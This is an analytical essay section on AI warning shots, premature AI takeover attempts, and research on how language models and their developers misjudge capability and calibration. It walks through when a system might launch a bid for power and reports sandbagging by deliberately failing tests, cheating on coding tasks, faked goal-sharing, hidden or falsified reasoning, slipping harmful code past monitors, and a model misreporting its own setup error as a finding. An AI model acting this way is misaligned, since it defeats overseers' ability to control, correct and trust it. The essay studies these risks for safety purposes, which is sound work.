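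People can also get used to warnings. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents, in which people who would rather carry on learn to ignore problems that don't immediately lead to disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists earlier signs, including models that cheated on coding problems or pretended to share their developers' goals, and predicts that later warnings will also be unclear.

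The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test so far, although OpenAI's agents weren't seeking power. It contributed to a partial pause at OpenAI and to Amodei's call for a slowdown, but not to any binding limit on how fast companies develop AI. The attack killed nobody, yet it changed what companies said and, briefly, what they did, so a more serious incident might have a larger effect.

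A greater fear of disaster could also speed up the race. In Tan's model, if a developer thinks its AI is safer than its rival's, a warning that doubles its estimate of the harm from a disaster also doubles its saviour premium.

A failed attempt might leave no one able to learn from it. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means transformative AI) points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably also doom itself. McCluskey's list of possible outcomes ranges from a useful alarm to a lifeless Earth. For this reason, titotal wants people to build defences against AI that is dangerous but beatable, even if they think nothing could stop a superintelligence. Governments could also draft their response in advance, because after a crisis they tend to adopt whichever policy is ready.

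## How well AI systems and their developers judge themselves

The danger of a premature bid for power depends partly on how badly AI systems can misjudge their chances. Nobody has measured this for a takeover, but researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own success at ordinary work, mostly programming. The results also matter to developers, who increasingly use models to check other models' work and must decide how far to trust them.

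### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks one can do from tasks one can't. A system can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose systems A and B each attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 50. A gives every task a 50 percent chance of success. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks will fail. B gives 99 percent to every task it can do and 90 percent to every task it can't. It discriminates perfectly between the two groups, but its average estimate is 94.5 percent, so it is overconfident by 44.5 percentage points. Anyone who knew the results could correct B by treating every estimate below 95 percent as a prediction of failure, but no cutoff would help with A because its estimates are all the same.

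Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the system gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it can do than to a randomly chosen task it can't, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1.

A system choosing among many jobs can do well by taking those with the highest estimated chance of success, even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they rank the jobs correctly. But to decide whether to make one irreversible attempt, it needs an accurate estimate.

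### Predicting success at programming

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise use it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

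Every model was overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and discrimination seemed to improve too. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend. The Claude models had more room to improve, since most discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

The second experiment made mistakes costly. Each model received 512 sequences of nine work contracts, one contract at a time. A contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that could perfectly predict which tasks it would solve would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

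The models had the results of their earlier contracts, but after repeated failures they all still put their average chance of success above 50 percent. Some nevertheless learned to decline more offers. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing.

The models that earned more, mainly the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, mostly became choosier rather than better at telling good contracts from bad. A hypothetical model that accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest, and succeeds at 65 percent of them, earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per offer, instead of nothing. Greater general ability didn't guarantee better choices, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

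Barkan and colleagues also found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, but went wrong because those estimates were too high. McCluskey's argument about premature takeover attempts depends on a system like this, which acts sensibly on a badly mistaken estimate. But many of the larger models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence made them decline many more contracts.

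In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software problems that needed many steps, such as reading files and running tests. After each step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering estimated their chances no better than the others.

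These are self-reports, which might differ from whatever guides a model's choices, although they predicted those choices well. The experiments also didn't compare the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and others in which language models usually predicted their own accuracy on trivia and hand-drawn pictures at least as well as people did. So overconfidence in AI systems isn't evidence that they judge themselves worse than people judge themselves.

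### Reviewing finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges work better once the work is done. They used 100 harder software problems, whose solutions changed an average of 107 lines across about four files. One agent wrote the solution, and another built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant, the reviewer had instructions to look for faults before giving an estimate.

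The last column of the table combines the average drops that the paper gives for correct and faulty solutions.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after ordinary review | Predicted after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | about 47% |

Looking for faults reduced the models' overconfidence, but all three remained overconfident by at least 20 points. It lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for correct solutions (11 points) as for faulty ones (12 points). A developer could get better-calibrated estimates from GPT by adjusting its ordinary ones statistically. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for faulty solutions and 5 for correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The larger drops for faulty solutions suggest that the search found real problems, but with only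 100 tasks, neither model's difference is statistically significant.

Suppose a developer accepted every solution its reviewer rated at 70 percent or higher. Ordinary review would let through 72 percent of the faulty solutions, and the search for faults would let through 45 percent. The search for faults cost 52 cents per solution instead of 23, so the expense is no reason to skip it. But a developer that relied on either kind of review for safety research would still accept a lot of bad work.

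Asking several companies' models for a second opinion may not help much either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting work, they agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail 87 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. When they were told to look for faults, they agreed 44 percent of the time, and 38 percent of the shared predictions were right. Similar systems can therefore make the same mistake, as assumed earlier in the discussion of correlated errors.

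GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those from other companies' models, whereas Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. All the models were overconfident about every model's work, so using another company's model as the reviewer would only partly solve the problem.

When Kaddour and colleagues showed reviewers unfinished work, confidence followed a different pattern. For Claude, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 percent at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27 percent. The estimate fell by 46 points on tasks that would succeed and by 38 on tasks that would fail, so a falling estimate did not predict failure. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet models, perhaps because they asked the model doing the work instead of a separate reviewer.

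### Why hard tasks produce the most overconfidence

People are typically overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

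Different subjects vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. They tell a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance is calculated from American life tables. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within a year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2 percent, when the real chance was 9.6 percent. On easier questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

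A simple explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty. Suppose a system's real chance of success averages 80 percent over its usual work, and its stated confidence moves only half as much as the real chance, p:

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5p

When a task has a 95 percent chance of success, the system's stated confidence is 87.5 percent, which is slightly too low. When the chance is 5 percent, its stated confidence is 42.5 percent, more than eight times the real chance. Its average confidence across ordinary work would still be exactly right, so a developer that checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

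Models that reason before answering judged their chances much better on the life-expectancy test. Their confidence averaged 53.5 percent and their actual chance of being right 54.2 percent, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 percent for the other models. When a question became 50 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 8 points for the reasoning models and 37 for the others. This is the best evidence that more advanced models can judge their chances well. However, a model can work out a life expectancy from familiar statistics. Michael and colleagues still found overconfidence on logic problems, where a model has to detect errors in its own reasoning.

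### Training models to know their limits

Ordinary training can make calibration worse. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that most tests and much reinforcement learning score answers only as right or wrong. Under such scoring, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, and a confident wrong answer scores no worse than a hesitant wrong one.

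Developers can change the reward so that honest confidence pays. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and its real chance of being right is p. If the penalty is the squared gap between q and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q = p, so a model does best by reporting its real chance. Damani and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues cite, have trained models with this kind of reward.

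In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught models a simpler skill, deciding in advance whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They had each model try every question five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched those results.

The method worked well on small open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-4B's decisions improved from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. On average, the models also kept all of their ability to solve problems. Training the models simply to imitate the correct decisions left them with an average of only 34 percent of that ability in mathematics and 20 percent in science. This loss also makes the training labels wrong, because a model can no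 longer solve the questions labeled as ones it can solve.

The trained skill carried over to the unfamiliar questions that Yang and colleagues tried, but larger models didn't gain more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.75 in mathematics and 0.57 in science, below the 1.7-billion-parameter model in both. That might be because stronger models have fewer failures to learn from. The method also needs many questions with known answers.

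Developers have a commercial reason to use such methods, since a model that accurately predicts which requests it will fail can handle the easy ones cheaply and pass on only the hard ones. Calibration on routine work will therefore probably improve even if nobody worries about takeovers.

### Judgement in the models of late 2026

All these experiments used models older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, which are far more capable. The evidence about how these newer models judge their own work is less direct.

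*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 percent of the standards that the group applies to its employees. One of Astra's mistakes was misjudging its own experiment on other models. It set their output limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own setup.

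Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard either, including the two that led Epoch AI's own capability index. The test measured the quality of the models' work, not whether they detected that it fell short.

METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models' judgement is improving but still lags well behind their ability to write code that passes a test. This gap matters because a system uses judgement to decide whether to attempt something, then carries it out with the skills that have advanced fastest.

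### How developers judge their own models

Developers claim that their new models are capable and safe, and OpenAI claimed both about GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said human-level AI had arrived, and that Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. The newsletter's own testers were also very impressed. Seven weeks later, Epoch AI published the result of 65 percent. These judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because an intern can be extremely useful and still hand in work that needs correction. But Astra was not "human-level" in the sense of being able to replace Epoch's staff.

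OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the company's most aligned so far. On computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model the company tested, even without the extra protections that customers normally get. Gray Swan later found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models, which supports the comparison. However, even the safest model on the market can be too dangerous to run a company's research without supervision.

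Some companies' accounts of their own models have turned out to be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after its tests and trials with users had gone well. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and that the company had put too much weight on the favourable results. That October, one of its executives announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website listing the problems replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature, and the executive deleted the claim. Within a year, however, OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems, so the claim was premature.

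The most serious correction came from the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that OpenAI had misjudged its controls as much as its models. Such cases can't show how often developers are wrong, because some errors may never become public.

Developers have also published evidence that makes their models look weaker. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tests. Naam adds that from June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably not have disclosed this.

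Independent experts also make the opposite mistake and underestimate AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra found in early 2026 that she had done so, after agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In November, METR estimated that the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks half the time, which supported her revised view.

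### Why capability is getting harder to measure

A developer needs a good test to know whether it has judged its model correctly, and good tests are becoming scarce. In the title of their November report, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

Part of the problem is the cost of timing people on METR's tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By the time the results came in, measuring the models might require harder tasks.

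The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would really be 12 or 62 hours. Measurements can therefore be reliable about the pace of progress but unreliable about how close a model is to a particular danger.

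Many other benchmarks are in worse condition. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight of them and could verify only one. Three were flawed, and the other four didn't include enough information to judge.

Access to a company helps outside evaluators, but only to a limited extent. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR had another AI read the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these checks made METR more confident that GPT-5 wasn't deliberately performing badly, and revealed many cases of cheating. The method depends on honest answers and readable reasoning, and some of the newest internal models reportedly hide or falsify their reasoning. METR had unusually good access when it assessed Anthropic, but researchers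 at both organisations remained very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

A developer cannot easily tell from its safety record whether it has estimated risk correctly. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious incident at 2 percent for each release, when the real chance is 10 percent. It would still have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten releases without an incident, compared with 82 percent if its estimate were correct. Ten releases without an incident are therefore only 2.3 times as likely if the estimate is correct. That is weak evidence, but managers who have seen nothing go wrong may find it convincing.

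### A first attempt without feedback

A bid for power is very hard, requires many steps, and has no earlier results to learn from, which are the conditions that produce the worst self-assessment. Small errors in judging each step can also compound into a large error about the whole plan. If a plan has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90 percent chance, the plan has a 12 percent chance of success. A system that rates each step at 95 percent would estimate that chance at 36 percent.

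The hard-easy effect adds a bias towards acting early. In the earlier timing rule, a system acts now if its chance of success now, A, is greater than its later chance, B, times the chance, q, that it will still be first. Overestimating A and B by the same factor wouldn't change the decision, but the hard-easy effect inflates low chances more than high ones, so it inflates A more than B when A is lower than B.

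Suppose A is 5 percent, B is 80 percent and q is 50 percent. The system should wait, because waiting gives it a 40 percent chance overall. With the confidence formula above, it estimates B correctly but puts A at 42.5 percent, so it acts now. An error that would be harmless if it affected both estimates equally can therefore make a system act when it should wait.

Still, nobody knows whether a system that misjudges its ability on programming tasks would also misjudge its power. A system that could plausibly threaten governments would be much more capable than any model in these experiments, and it might distrust its own estimates for the reasons given here. The risk aversion that Barkan and colleagues found would also hold it back. Or it might begin an attempt and abandon it if its confidence fell midway, as Claude's did.

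An AI system could also practise parts of the task, though it couldn't rehearse how governments and rival systems would respond. Attempts at hacking, persuasion and avoiding detection give feedback, and developers' safety tests provide some of this feedback if the system learns its results.

Developers that hand over their research to AI have a better chance of judging correctly, because they can do so gradually and check the results at each stage. The weak point is safety research, where a developer that relies on its model's own reviews could work for a long time before noticing an error. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves little time to fix this. Calibration will probably be good by then for work with known answers, but there is no comparable reason to expect it for decisions nobody has made before.

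Better calibration also carries risks. It would remove the early, clumsy attempts that might alert people, and Barkan and colleagues note that it could also help a system hide its abilities. Suppose a model tries to look weak by scoring exactly 50 percent on a test, but wrongly predicts that it can solve every question. It tries half the questions and deliberately fails the rest. If it solves only 80 percent of those it tries, it scores 40 percent, and a large enough shortfall could reveal the deception. A model that predicted its accuracy correctly would try enough questions to score 50 percent.

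Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring models' confidence on tests in which they try to slip harmful code past a monitor. If a model expected to succeed half the time but succeeded one time in twenty, its developer could expect it to try too early and get caught. If the expected and actual success rates converged over successive models, the developer would lose that protection and would need stronger monitoring before the next release.
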